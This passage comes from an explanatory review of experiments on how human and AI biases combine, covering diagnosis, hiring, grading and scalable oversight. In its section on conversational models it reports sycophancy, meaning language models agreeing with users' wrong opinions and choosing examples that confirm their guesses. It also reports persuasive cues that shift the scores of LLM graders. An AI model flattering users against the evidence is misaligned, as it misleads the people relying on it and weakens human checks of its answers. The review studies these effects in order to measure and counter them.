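| Resistance: the recruiter notices the AI's bias and ignores its advice | 55 | 55 |

Adding the separate effects of the person's bias and the AI's bias predicts the results of copying and offsetting. Reinforcement is an interaction, so researchers who claim to have found it must show that the AI affects biased people more than unbiased ones. Showing that people became more biased after using a biased AI is not enough, because copying has the same result.

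A conversational model can adapt to its user, which makes these outcomes harder to separate. A system that gives a fixed recommendation or score is a simpler case, because the person can't change its output.

### A screening tool that finds too much dengue

In the experiment by von Felten and colleagues, 46 adults in the United Kingdom, most with little medical knowledge, read the symptoms of invented patients. For each patient they chose between the common cold, influenza and dengue, saw an AI's diagnosis, and could then change their answer. They did this for 60 patients with each of two AI models, in random order.

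The researchers trained one model on equal numbers of patients with each disease and another on cases that were about 90 percent dengue, a flaw known as class imbalance. On the same test cases, the balanced model was right 82 percent of the time and the unbalanced one 73 percent. But participants saw 30 right and 30 wrong diagnoses from each model, so the two seemed equally accurate and differed only in their pattern of errors.

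The researchers' regression gives the odds of each answer. With the effect of repeated trials left out, those odds imply the following shares:

| Answer | Balanced AI, before advice | Balanced AI, after advice | Unbalanced AI, before advice | Unbalanced AI, after advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common cold | 39% | 44% | 36% | 31% |
| Influenza | 37% | 34% | 39% | 35% |
| Dengue | 25% | 22% | 25% | 34% |

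Advice from the balanced model made dengue answers slightly less common, while advice from the unbalanced model made them clearly more common. Over the session, dengue answers became rarer with the balanced model and more frequent with the unbalanced one. The same trends appeared in the answers participants gave before seeing the advice for that patient, so they were not merely copying the diagnosis on the screen. Von Felten and colleagues conclude that class imbalance and base-rate neglect reinforce each other.

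Participants also resisted the unbalanced model. When they were wrong and the AI was right, they accepted the correction in 55 percent of cases with the balanced model, but in only 12 percent with the unbalanced one. When they were right and the AI was wrong, they kept their answer in 58 percent of cases with the balanced model and 75 percent with the unbalanced one. The researchers suggest that people noticed the lopsided diagnoses and stopped relying on the AI.

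Wariness can't be the whole explanation, though. With the unbalanced model, participants gave up a right answer in 25 percent of the cases where the advice was wrong, about twice the rate at which they accepted a correction. A person who only trusted the AI less would have no reason to prefer the wrong advice.

### Testing the claim of reinforcement

The word "mutual" is too strong for this experiment. The researchers fixed the AI's diagnoses in advance, so the participants' bias could not make the AI's worse. At most, the AI influenced the participants.

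The study also could not test whether the two biases have a joint effect larger than the sum of their separate effects. The researchers varied the AI's bias but only observed the participants' base-rate neglect. They had no group without that neglect, so they could not calculate an interaction contrast. After advice, dengue answers were 12 points more common with the unbalanced model than with the balanced one (34 percent against 22). If the same switch of models raised dengue answers from 2 to 14 percent among people who use base rates properly, the two biases would simply add. If it raised them only from 2 to 5 percent, the AI's bias would have a larger effect on people who neglect base rates, which would be reinforcement. The significant interaction in the regression is between the advice and the type of model. It shows only that the two models gave different advice and that people responded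 to it.

It is also unclear how much base-rate neglect participants had for the AI to reinforce. Before receiving advice, they chose influenza about as often as the cold, which counts as neglect under the researchers' test, but chose dengue less often than the cold, which does not. Yet with the unbalanced model, dengue answers grew more common over time, while the trend for influenza was small and could easily be chance.

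The instructions described dengue as very rare, with six locally acquired cases reported in Europe, so anyone who took this seriously would almost never have chosen it. By this stricter standard, choosing dengue 25 percent of the time shows severe neglect of the base rate. But in the balanced condition the researchers had divided the patients evenly among the three diseases, so 25 percent is slightly below dengue's actual share of one third.

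There are also statistical reasons for caution. The researchers preregistered the tests of reliance, but they label the analysis of compound bias exploratory because they changed its method after preregistering. Their regression covers about 11,000 answers from 46 people but has no term for differences between people, which probably makes the results look more certain than they are. Everyone also used both models, so habits picked up from one could have carried over to the other.

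The experiment does support the claim that a biased AI moved people's answers towards its own errors, including answers they gave before seeing its advice. To test for reinforcement, a researcher could give the base rates to only half the participants, or measure each person's base-rate neglect beforehand with a separate task, and then compare the AI's effect on the two groups.

### Hiring and lending

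Experiments on discrimination come closer to such a test, because the researchers measured people's own preferences separately. In *No Thoughts Just AI*, by Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 528 people in the United States chose job candidates to interview. In each scenario they read five résumés and had four minutes to pick three. Two candidates were White, two were both Black, both Asian or both Hispanic, and the fifth was clearly unqualified. The researchers had checked that the other four were about equally qualified.

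Each participant judged one scenario without AI and three with simulated AI recommendations: one neutral, one moderately biased and one severely biased. The moderate bias either matched or reversed the preferences that three real language models had shown when the researchers used them to rank résumés. The figures below are for high-status jobs, such as construction manager.

| AI recommendations | Recommendations favouring White candidates | Participants picking mostly White candidates |
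|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49% |
| Neutral | 50% | 49% |
| Moderate bias for White candidates | 74% | 75% |
| Severe bias for White candidates | 100% | 90% |
| Moderate bias against White candidates | 26% | 25% |
| Severe bias against White candidates | 0% | 9% |

Participants' choices matched those of a moderately biased AI almost exactly. When the AI was severely biased, their choices were 9 or 10 points less biased than the AI's, and 14 or 15 points less biased for low-status jobs. Participants therefore resisted severe bias to some extent, but it still produced the most lopsided choices.

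The task makes the shift look larger than it was for the candidates. Participants who pick three of the four qualified candidates must take two from one group and one from the other, so a slight nudge decides which group gets the majority. When 90 percent of participants picked mostly White candidates, White candidates received about 63 percent of the interview places, compared with 50 percent without AI. That is still a substantial gap between equally qualified people.

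Participants seem to have copied the AI's bias. Without AI, they showed no clear preference on average, so there was little human bias for the AI to worsen. Individuals could still have leaned in opposite directions, but Wilson and colleagues also measured each person's beliefs about race and status, using direct questions and an implicit association test, which infers associations from how quickly people sort words and pictures. Neither score helped predict who would follow the AI. But each person made only one decision in each condition, so the experiment could have missed a modest link.

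Participants who called the recommendations unimportant resisted severe bias better when it matched common stereotypes. It then changed their decisions by only 4 percent on average, compared with 49 percent when it went against the stereotypes. Perhaps people recognise a familiar prejudice more easily than an unfamiliar one. Wilson and colleagues also cite a 2024 experiment by Rosenthal-von der Pütten and Sach in which people relied less on recommendations once they noticed the bias.

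Taking the implicit association test before the hiring task seemed to make choices about 13 percent less stereotypical. The overall pattern was statistically significant but none of the individual comparisons was, so the test's value as a remedy is uncertain.

#### When professionals decide

The larger study by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, tests reinforcement more directly. In it, 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany each chose one person from each of 12 pairs. The people in the pairs were real and had earlier done timed sums or decided how much of a loan to repay. The professionals earned more if they chose people who had done well on the sums or repaid more.

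Before choosing, participants said which kinds of applicant they preferred. One group then chose without AI help. Another saw grades from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and a third saw grades from a "generic" AI that used both, favouring men and, less strongly, Germans. The researchers warned the third group that relying on this AI could lead them to discriminate.

The professionals followed the two AI systems equally often. Even when the AI graded one applicant clearly higher, they chose that applicant only about 55 percent of the time. They would have earned more by always following either AI.

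Without AI, the professionals favoured women and Germans. The fair AI removed the preference for women but left the one for Germans. The generic AI made them favour men instead of women, so its gender bias more than offset theirs.

Gaudeul and colleagues then compared people's choices with the preferences they had stated at the start. People who preferred men chose more men, and this link was equally strong with the fair AI, the generic AI and no AI. This is what we would expect if the AI's bias and the person's own bias add together. If the generic AI had reinforced people's own biases, their preferences would have affected their choices more when they used it. Using percentages or log-odds makes little difference here, because choice rates stayed near 50 percent, where the two scales rise almost in proportion.

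The paper also concludes that professionals followed the generic AI more often when it shared their preferences. This would happen even without confirmation bias if the AI's effect were simply added to each person's own preference. Suppose the AI recommends the man, and this raises his chance of being chosen by 5 percentage points whoever is deciding. A recruiter who prefers men goes from choosing him 55 percent of the time to 60 percent, and one who prefers women goes from 45 to 50 percent. The first recruiter follows the AI more often, although its recommendation affected both equally.

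The evidence is limited because the researchers showed participants a summary of their stated preferences before they chose, which may have strengthened the influence of those preferences in every group. Finding no difference also does not prove that there is none, though with this many participants a large one would probably have shown up.

The AI had a much greater effect in the experiment by Wilson and colleagues. Their candidates were about equally qualified, so a recommendation could decide between them, whereas the Italian and German applicants differed in age, income, education and interview score. The log-odds rule predicts such a difference in effect. The warning and the professionals' experience may also have limited the AI's influence. A forecast for a real employer would therefore depend on how often its candidates are about equally qualified.

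### After the AI is gone

A person may also keep an AI's bias after they stop using it. Vicente and Matute (2023), in *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, tested this with images of invented tissue samples made up of dark and light cells. Participants judged whether each sample showed an invented disease by which colour was more common. The researchers varied at random which colour meant disease. A simulated AI gave the right answer for most samples, but was always wrong when a sample was 40 percent dark and 60 percent light.

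In the first experiment, with 169 students, those who had the AI misjudged an average of 2.2 of the ten samples with this split, compared with 0.7 for those who worked alone. The next two experiments, with about 200 people each, added a second phase in which some participants lost or gained the AI. The table shows the share of errors on samples with this split.

| Group | First phase | Second phase |
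|---|---|---|
| Experiment 2: AI, then no AI | 35% | 18% |
| Experiment 2: no AI in either phase | 6% | 5% |
| Experiment 3: AI, then no AI | 37% | 33% |
| Experiment 3: no AI, then AI | 7% | 37% |

After the researchers removed the AI, nearly half of its effect remained in experiment 2 and most of it remained in experiment 3. People who had used the AI also tended to extend its error to new samples with equal numbers of dark and light cells. Practising without the AI beforehand did not protect people, although Vicente and Matute had expected it to.

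Noticing the AI's errors did not reliably protect people either. In experiment 3, 81 percent of participants said they had detected mistakes in its recommendations. Many of them must therefore have followed it or later repeated its errors despite knowing it was fallible.

These participants had almost no bias of their own, with an unaided error rate of 5 to 7 percent, but they acquired one from the AI. This is a problem for any combination rule that treats a person's bias as a fixed input. If a hospital measures its radiologists' biases before installing new software, those measurements may be out of date after a few months of use.

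It is unclear how long an inherited bias lasts, because the second phase followed straight after the first. Vicente and Matute suggest that participants kept the bias either because they had learned a new rule from the AI or because they needed time to start checking the samples carefully again. The errors on samples with equal numbers of cells support the first explanation. Participants also never found out which answers were right, so a radiologist who later sees biopsy results might lose an inherited bias sooner.

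### How a small bias can grow

Many AI systems learn from human judgements, so a bias can pass from people to an AI and back to people. Glickman and Sharot (2024), in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, built such a chain in three steps:

- Fifty people saw groups of 12 faces for half a second and judged whether each group looked more sad or more happy on average. Half of the groups were sadder, but people answered "sad" 53 percent of the time.
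- The researchers trained a neural network on these 5,000 answers. It answered "sad" for 65 percent of new groups.
- Fifty new people judged groups of faces alone and then with the network. They always answered first, saw the network's answer, and could change their own. Their first answers were "sad" 50 percent of the time when they worked alone, 51 percent in the first block of trials with the network and 61 percent in the last.

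The network exaggerated the bias because the answers it learned from were inconsistent. When the faces do little to predict which answer a person will choose, the network predicts best by always giving the more common answer. Glickman and Sharot checked this by training the network on other labels. When the labels were correct apart from a 3-point tilt towards "sad", its answers had the same tilt. When the labels were random with a 3-point tilt, it answered "sad" every time. A small human bias may therefore grow most in tasks where people often disagree.

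In a chain made up only of people, by contrast, the middle group said "sad" 55 percent of the time after studying the first group's answers. The people who then saw the middle group's answers did not become noticeably more biased.

#### The AI's answers and the AI's name

The network's answers were more biased than the people's, and participants may also have trusted the network more because it was an AI. To separate these influences, Glickman and Sharot ran two more groups with the labels swapped. One group saw the network's answers labeled as human, and the other saw human answers labeled as AI. The table shows the rise in "sad" answers, in percentage points, over the rate when people worked alone.

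| | Labelled as a person | Labelled as an AI |
|---|---|---|
| Answers from people | 0.9 | 2.5 |
| Answers from the network | 3.9 | 6.4 |

In this experiment, the combined effect of an AI's bias and people's greater readiness to follow an AI was close to the sum of their separate effects. The separate effects of the network's answers and the AI label add up to a rise of 5.5 points, and the actual rise with both present was 6.4. The interaction between them was not significant. With 50 people in each group, the extra 0.9 points could be chance or a small real effect.

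#### Why one measurement is not enough

People's first answers had barely changed by the end of the first block with the network, but by the last block the bias was more than 11 points. An experiment that ended after the first block would have found almost no effect.

The invented example below shows how a single measurement can mislead. People start with a bias of 3 points, and an AI trained on their answers has a bias of 12, four times as large. In each round, people's bias moves a quarter of the way towards the AI's. In one version, the AI stays the same. In the other, the developer retrains it after each round on people's latest answers, and its bias is again four times theirs.

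| | Fixed AI | People using it | Retrained AI | People using it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | 3.0 | – | 3.0 |
| Round 1 | 12.0 | 5.3 | 12.0 | 5.3 |
| Round 2 | 12.0 | 6.9 | 21.0 | 9.2 |
| Round 3 | 12.0 | 8.2 | 36.8 | 16.1 |

A study that ended after the first round would measure the same rise of about 2.3 points in both versions. By the third round, people's bias has risen by 5.2 points with the fixed AI and by 13.1 with the retrained one. Tripling the first-round rise to estimate the third-round total gives 6.8 points, which is too high for the fixed AI and about half the correct figure for the retrained one. With the fixed AI, people's bias can never pass 12 points, but with retraining it grows by 75 percent each round until it reaches a ceiling.

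Such growth is not inevitable. If people lost half of their bias between rounds, perhaps because they learned how their cases turned out, it would shrink from 3.0 to 2.0 points over three rounds even with retraining. Without the AI, it would fall to 0.4, so the AI would still slow the recovery. Some correction did occur in the experiment, where the first group answered "sad" 57 percent of the time in their opening block but only 52 percent afterwards.

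The experiment covers only one cycle of the loop. The people in the last step learned from the network, but the researchers did not train a new network on their answers, so the "snowball effect" that Glickman and Sharot describe is an extrapolation. These people had also lost their initial bias before they interacted with the network. The interaction brought the bias back and enlarged it, which is closer to picking up a bias from the network than to worsening one they still had.

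#### Replications and doubts

Glickman and Sharot replicated the main effect with a different task, in which 120 people estimated what percentage of moving dots were moving right. Participants gave their own estimate before they saw the algorithm's. After 30 trials with an algorithm that overestimated by about 25 points, people's own average overestimate rose from 0.6 to 2.7 points. In a follow-up with 50 people and five times as many trials, the average overestimate reached 5.0 points and was still growing. An accurate algorithm made people more accurate, much as the balanced AI made dengue answers rarer. People thought the accurate algorithm had influenced them more than the biased one, although both had influenced them equally.

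Other researchers have found similar effects with different tasks. Vicente and Matute describe an experiment by Adam and colleagues in which biased recommendations strongly influenced how both experts and non-experts responded to mental health emergencies. People who didn't receive the recommendations made unbiased decisions. This supports the idea that people copy an AI's bias, but again provides little evidence about whether the AI reinforces a bias they already have.

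Collins gives a more general reason for doubt in *Why I don't trust most human-AI interaction experimental research*, arguing that an experimental field deserves suspicion if it hasn't changed its practices in the last decade, as psychology did after its replication crisis. The evidence here is uneven by that measure. Gaudeul and colleagues preregistered their hypotheses, and Vicente and Matute preregistered the two experiments on inherited bias. But the claim that class imbalance and base-rate neglect reinforce each other, which matters most for a combination rule, has the weakest support because it rests on an exploratory analysis of 46 people. Until someone varies both biases in one experiment, it is better to start by assuming that their effects add in a single session with a fixed AI. For longer use, a forecast should also account for how quickly people learn the AI's errors.

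## How do a language model's failure modes combine with those of its user?

Unlike the screening and hiring tools in the previous experiments, a language model in conversation takes the user's message as part of its input. A doctor who asks "What could explain this rash?" may get a different answer from one who asks "This is just eczema, isn't it?" about the same patient. Developers often measure a model's error rate on a fixed set of questions, and that rate applies to the second doctor only if suggesting a diagnosis doesn't affect it.

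The error rate that users meet depends on what they say:

model's error rate in use = (share of users with a right view × error rate after a right view) + (share of users with a wrong view × error rate after a wrong view)

Suppose people ask a model yes-or-no questions and always state their own view, which is wrong 40 percent of the time. On a fixed set of test questions with no stated view, the model errs 10 percent of the time. But the model is sycophantic, meaning it tends to agree with the user against the evidence, so it errs 5 percent of the time when the user is right and 40 percent when the user is wrong. Its error rate in use is 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 40, or 19 percent.

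For the second step, suppose users keep their view when the model agrees and switch half the time when it disagrees. The model contradicts 240 of the 400 wrong views, and users correct 120 of those, which leaves 280 wrong. It also contradicts 30 of the 600 right views, and users abandon 15. The final error rate is therefore 29.5 percent. A forecast based on the fixed-question rate would have been 25 percent.

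Real models have shown large effects of this kind. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) cites a 2025 study by Wang and colleagues in which simply stating a wrong opinion led models to agree with it 64 percent of the time on average. The rate ranged from 47 to 95 percent across seven model families, so one model's rate is a poor guide to another's.

An earlier message that reveals no opinion can still change a model's answers. In *Conditional Cognitive Biases in LLMs*, Weerasekara, Kamarthi and Isaacs (2026) tested eight models from 2024 for nine biases, including anchoring and confirmation bias. They gave each model the same decisions to make with no earlier message, after a neutral message from a user, and after a message that displayed one of the nine biases. Their score measures how far misleading wording shifts a model's decision, from 0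 (no shift) to 1 (the largest shift).

| Model | No earlier message | Neutral message | Biased message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.350 | 0.436 | 0.401 |
| GPT-4o | 0.378 | 0.397 | 0.378 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.393 | 0.293 | 0.330 |

A neutral message raised the score in seven of the eight models, and in most of them a biased message raised it by less. With GPT-4o the two effects cancelled out, so comparing only the first and last columns would suggest that conversation made no difference. Part of the rise may be noise. The score ignores the direction of a shift, so more erratic answers would also raise it.

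*Language Models Embody and Amplify Human Cognitive Distortions* (Marin-Llobet, Lehr and Banaji, 2026) argues that models exaggerate human biases and pass them back to people. However, Weerasekara and colleagues found no sign that a user's bias brings out the same bias in the model within a single exchange. For example, a message that displayed anchoring did not make the model especially prone to anchoring.

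### Sycophancy and confirmation bias

Sycophancy changes what the model tells the user, while confirmation bias changes how the user treats it. Suppose that users with confirmation bias switch only 20 percent of the time when the model contradicts them, instead of 50 percent. With the other numbers from the example unchanged, the final error rates are:

| | Model without sycophancy | Sycophantic model |
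|---|---|---|
| Users without confirmation bias | 25.0% | 29.5% |
| Users with confirmation bias | 34.0% | 35.8% |

Adding the separate effects predicts 38.5 percent for the bottom right cell, which is too high. Sycophancy removes contradictions that users with confirmation bias would mostly have dismissed anyway, so the effects of the two biases partly overlap.

The biases can also reinforce each other. Suppose users without confirmation bias ask neutral questions, and only those with the bias reveal their view. Sycophancy then has no effect on the first group, whose error rate stays at 25 percent. Adding the separate effects now gives 34 percent for the bottom right cell, which is below the actual 35.8 percent. A forecaster would need to know how people phrase their questions as well as how they treat the answers.

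#### A guessing game with a chatbot

Batista and Griffiths tested how a chatbot's agreement affects people's beliefs. They showed 557 people the numbers 2-4-6 and asked them to find the rule behind the sequence, which was that all three numbers are even. In each of three rounds, participants stated a rule and rated how likely it was to be right. Between rounds, OpenAI's GPT-5.1 gave them another sequence that fitted the true rule. The researchers varied the model's instructions for choosing that sequence.

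| How the chatbot chose examples | Found the rule | Change in confidence (100-point scale) |
|---|---|---|
| To fit the participant's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| No special instructions | 5.9% | +5.4 |
| To contradict the participant's guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| At random from a list of even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 |

In a fifth group, the researchers told the chatbot to be enthusiastic and validating but gave it no instructions on how to choose examples, and 11.8 percent of participants found the rule. The ordinary chatbot had much the same effect as one told to confirm people's guesses.

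A person can be misled in this way without any confirmation bias. Suppose a user thinks the rule is equally likely to be "even numbers" or "even numbers that go up by two", and that one in ten random sequences of even numbers goes up by two. The chatbot offers 8-10-12. If the user assumes the chatbot picked at random from the sequences that fit the rule, 8-10-12 is ten times as likely under the narrow rule, so the user's confidence in that rule rises from 50 to 91 percent. A second such example raises it to 99 percent. But the chatbot chose the examples to match the user's guess, so they are not evidence for either rule over the other. Treating them as random is close to signal-dependence neglect.

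The experiment therefore provides little evidence about how sycophancy combines with confirmation bias. In the psychologist Peter Wason's original 1960 version of the game, people chose their own examples and mostly picked ones that fitted their guess. Here the chatbot chose them, so participants could not search selectively, and the researchers did not measure their confirmation bias separately. Batista and Griffiths write that sycophantic AI compounds people's tendency to seek confirmation, but they did not test for that interaction.

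The size of the drop in confidence is also uncertain, because 16 percent of participants in the group with random examples gave no final rating, compared with 2 percent in the group whose guesses the chatbot confirmed. The difference in discovery between confirming and contradicting examples could be due to chance, but the much larger difference between random examples and the ordinary chatbot almost certainly isn't.

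Experiments on opinions have given mixed results. Batista and Griffiths describe a 2025 experiment by Rathje and colleagues in which brief conversations with a sycophantic chatbot made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain. The 2026 study *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* compared four versions of a chatbot, from objective to strongly sycophantic. Participants changed their opinion ratings in about 37 percent of discussions, and their confidence rose by an average of 0.38 points on a five-point scale. The average rise did not differ significantly between versions. Talking a question through may make people more confident even when the chatbot does not flatter them, so without an objective version for comparison, researchers could mistake an effect of conversation for an effect of sycophancy.

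### Checking an AI's answer

Users can check a model's answer against other sources, but confirmation bias may weaken the check. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, studied this as a problem for scalable oversight, which is research into how people can supervise AI systems that know more than they do. They gave 106 freelancers 48 questions, each with two possible answers, about surgery, contract law, evidence law and the invented language Lojban. Participants worked through each question in this order:

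- They gave a probability for each answer.
- They read an answer and argument from GPT-4, and gave their probabilities again.
- They researched the question online for about 20 minutes, without using AI, and gave their final probabilities.

GPT-4 was right on 75 percent of the questions, and the researchers told participants only that it was right most of the time. Half of the participants also received a list of points to check, which GPT-4 had written.

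Participants were more confident in GPT-4's answer after their research than before, even when the answer was wrong. Recchia and colleagues interpret this as confirmation bias, suggesting that participants grew more confident in GPT-4's conclusion whenever they found support for any of its claims. In the later of two waves of participants, a $15 bonus for the most right answers did not prevent the effect.

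Another possible explanation is that questions that mislead GPT-4 also have misleading evidence online, so careful research would push people towards the wrong answer whether or not they had seen GPT-4's. Ten other people researched the questions without any AI answer and were right 73 percent of the time, almost the same as the 73 and 74 percent in the two main groups. To separate the explanations, a researcher would need to compare these groups on the questions that GPT-4 got wrong.

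Either way, the research was a weak safeguard. Someone who had skipped it and always accepted GPT-4's answer would have scored 75 percent. The list of points to check did not help, perhaps because experts judged only about 40 percent of the points likely to lead a non-expert in a useful direction.

In an earlier experiment, Recchia and colleagues had 192 people discuss four similar questions with the older model GPT-3.5. The model had answered three of each person's four questions correctly when the researchers asked it directly beforehand. Participants' accuracy rose from 55 percent before the conversation to 71 percent after it, below the model's 75 percent.

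Half of the participants first read arguments that the model had written for both answers. They moved towards the model's original answer by 1.07 in log-odds, compared with 1.60 for the others. They were also more accurate when that answer was wrong, and not clearly less accurate when it was right. This would mean they became better at judging when the model was right, as well as warier of it, but the researchers had not planned this analysis, and the difference in overall accuracy could be due to chance.

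The conversations also show that a model can do better when talking with a person than on fixed questions. In 72 of them, the participant reached the right answer although the model's original answer was wrong. In 20 of those, the model argued for the right answer during the conversation.

### When both miss the same thing

A second reader helps most when they catch what the first one misses. If a person and a model each overlook 20 percent of dangerous findings, multiplying the two rates gives the share that both overlook, 4 percent, only if their misses are unrelated. In the invented example below, some findings are harder than others for both of them.

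| Findings | Number | Person misses | Model misses | Both miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 800 | 40 | 40 | 2 |
| Hard | 200 | 160 | 160 | 128 |
| All | 1,000 | 200 | 200 | 130 |

Within each row, the misses are independent. Both miss 80 percent of the hard findings, so they miss 64 percent of them together. Yet the total is 130 joint misses, more than three times the 40 that multiplication predicts. When the two have the same miss rate m, the general formula is

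joint miss rate = m² + r × m × (1 − m)

where r is the correlation between their misses. Here r is about 0.56, which gives 0.04 + 0.56 × 0.16, or 13 percent. With a correlation of 1, the second reader would catch nothing and the joint rate would be 20 percent.

Adding readers does not solve the problem if they share the same weakness. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, a 2026 study of models that grade answers, found that a majority vote among the graders did not reliably improve accuracy because their errors were related.

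The table's figures also hold only if the person reads each case as carefully as they would alone. Suppose that they feel reassured when the model flags nothing, so they miss 90 percent of the hard findings that the model missed and 20 percent of the easy ones. Joint misses then rise from 130 to 152. A hospital could estimate the lower total by having the person and the model read the same cases separately, but it could estimate the higher one only by observing people as they use the model.

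#### A narrow question

The user's own question may create a shared blind spot. Shin (2026), in *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models*, wrote 64 radiology reports that each described a lung nodule and an unrelated danger, such as a collapsed lung under pressure. Four models received each report with different instructions. When the instruction was to report all significant findings, they mentioned the danger almost every time. When it was to provide a detailed work-up of the nodule, they mentioned it much less often:

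| Model | Danger mentioned |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 8% |
| GPT-4o mini | 9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 48% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 53% |

A third instruction, to report only the nodule, brought the figure to zero for every model. The models were following that instruction, but a doctor who asks for a work-up of a nodule would presumably still want to hear about a collapsed lung.

People make similar omissions. Shin cites an experiment in which 83 percent of radiologists searching a chest scan for nodules failed to report a picture of a gorilla that researchers had added to the scan. In another, 11 of 12 ophthalmologists missed signs of iron toxicity when asked whether the patient had melanoma.

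If a doctor is thinking only about a nodule and asks only about the nodule, the question narrows the model's focus too. Their misses would then be correlated, even if they would be unrelated when the doctor asks an open question. Shin did not measure how often a doctor and a model miss the same danger, so the size of this correlation is unknown. The reports also stated the danger in words, whereas a doctor may have to spot it in an image.

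Changing the second reader's instructions may help more than adding another reader with the same ones. In Shin's test of 24 cases, a separate, open-ended AI check of the first model's output restored every omitted finding. A hospital would still have to consider the cost of running this check on every case and following up on the results.

### Several biases inside one model

A model's own error rate may result from several biases. Lyu, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Debiasing Large Language Models for Decision-Making*, added misleading sentences to questions with two possible answers. One sentence said that the wrong option was the answer to 70 percent of the questions, another that most people favoured it, and a third that choosing the right option would be severely punished if it turned out to be wrong. The models received these sentences one at a time or all together. The table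 shows the share of right answers for some of the models and tasks.

| Model and task | Misleading statistic | Claimed majority | Threat of punishment | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, finance | 88.0% | 87.0% | 52.0% | 19.0% |
| GPT-4o, law | 52.0% | 85.0% | 54.0% | 9.0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B, finance | 84.2% | 85.6% | 90.5% | 73.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, law | 59.4% | 1.2% | 71.4% | 26.8% |

The main results don't include an error rate for questions without a misleading sentence. Every combination rule except "the strongest bias decides" needs that rate, so the results allow only a rough test. On the finance questions, GPT-4o's error rate with one misleading sentence was 12, 13 or 48 percent, depending on the sentence, and 81 percent with all three. Addition predicts the sum of the three single-sentence rates minus twice the rate without any of the sentences, which is at most 73 percent.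 The log-odds rule would predict 81 percent if GPT-4o's error rate without any of the sentences were about 6 percent. But each condition had only 100 questions, so chance could explain the gap between 73 and 81 percent.

None of the five rules from the hospital example fits Llama 3.1 8B's results on the legal questions. The claimed majority alone led to errors on 98.8 percent of the questions, but adding the other two sentences cut the error rate to 73.2 percent. All five rules predict a combined error rate of at least 98.8 percent, unless one of the other two sentences, used alone, makes the model more accurate.

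It is also debatable how much of this is bias. A model that estimates that 70 percent of the answers are "B" has a reason to lean towards B, just as people had a reason to follow an AI that researchers had described as accurate. A threat of punishment for one kind of mistake is a reason to avoid an answer that risks that mistake, even if the answer is probably right. Several such reasons together should change more answers than one alone.

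Remedies for bias can also fail when biases are combined. When Lyu and colleagues warned GPT-4o about bias, it correctly answered 69, 90 or 14 percent of a set of medical questions, depending on which of three misleading sentences was included, but none when all three were. Having the model find and rewrite the biased sentences, repeatedly if necessary, raised its accuracy with all three to 88 percent.

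#### Models that grade answers

Many developers use language models to grade other models' answers, and researchers have catalogued these graders' biases in detail. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* reports that one of the more accurate graders still changed 14.7 percent of its verdicts when two answers swapped places. In *The Silent Judge*, a 2025 study of claimed authorship, GPT-4o's verdicts on one set of texts shifted by 14 percentage points depending on which answer was labeled "human" and which "unknown". *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* applies a list of nine biases, including preferences for longer answers and answers that cite an authority. *Grounded but Not Immune* lists a dozen earlier studies, most of which concern one kind of cue.

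Few experiments vary these biases together. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) comes close, varying both the stated author of a text and its real source. In an analysis that excluded the two least discerning graders, the label changed scores by 0.47 points, the real source had no significant effect, and the interaction was −0.02, which is consistent with the two effects adding together. But this is a weak test of addition, because the researchers had matched the texts for quality and the source had hardly any effect for the label to interact with.

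*Can You Trick the Grader?* (2025) tested every pair of seven persuasive cues and found that two together could shift a grader's scores more than three times as far as one. But its table shows only the ten most effective of the 21 pairs, so readers can't tell from it whether the effect of a pair is usually larger than the sum of the two cues' separate effects.

Averages across cues can also mislead. *Inside the Unfair Judge* found that favourable cues raised one grader's scores slightly on average, but one of the cues raised them strongly and two lowered them. A forecaster who applied the average to every cue would predict the wrong direction for those two.

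Even separating two biases can be difficult. *Judging the Judges*, a 2026 comparison of remedies, at first confused a preference for longer answers with a preference for answers in a certain position. The corrected analysis found that a remedy for one bias had smaller and less consistent effects on the others than first reported. Showing the answers in both orders, a common remedy for position bias, reduced one model's agreement with human graders from 83.5 to 76 percent on deliberately difficult cases.

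## Can combined behaviour be predicted without measuring each bias?

Predicting combined behaviour from separate biases requires measuring each bias and knowing how they combine, and both are hard to do. Researchers can instead measure the combined effect without knowing which biases are involved. They show people an AI's advice, record how often their final decisions are right, and use that record to predict what will happen when the advice or the rules change.

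Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, which they revised in August 2026, developed a method of this kind and tested it on fact-checking. In their experiment, people judge whether a statement is true or false after an AI gives the probability that it is true. The AI's probabilities must be calibrated, so that 70 percent of the statements it rates at 70 percent really are true. The method then rests on one quantity:

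V(x) = the chance that a person classifies a case correctly after seeing a calibrated AI probability of x

Economists call V a sufficient statistic, because a designer who knows it needs no other information about how people behave.

### One curve in place of many biases

Suppose the AI gives a statement a 90 percent chance of being true. Some people will discount this, some will overrate their own knowledge, and some will not look anything up because the AI seems sure. V(0.9) is the net effect of these reactions on how often people are right, so it already includes any cancelling or reinforcing between biases at 90 percent. V also counts the decisions themselves, whereas an average estimate can hide how many people cross a cut-off.

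V gives a rule for dividing cases between people and the AI. If the AI decides alone, it answers "true" when x is above 0.5 and "false" when x is below 0.5, so its accuracy is the larger of x and 1 − x. A person who sees the AI's probability is right with probability V(x), so the designer should automate a case whenever V(x) is below the AI's accuracy.

In an invented example, the AI gives a probability of 0.5 for half the cases and 0.9 for the other half. People are right 65 percent of the time when they see 0.5 and 85 percent when they see 0.9.

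| Who decides | Cases at 0.5 | Cases at 0.9 | All cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI decides everything | 50% | 90% | 70% |
| People decide everything and see the AI's probability | 65% | 85% | 75% |
| People decide the cases at 0.5, the AI decides those at 0.9 | 65% | 90% | 77.5% |

People add their own knowledge when the AI's confidence is low, but they sometimes wrongly overrule it when its confidence is high. The best policy involves people only in the low-confidence cases.

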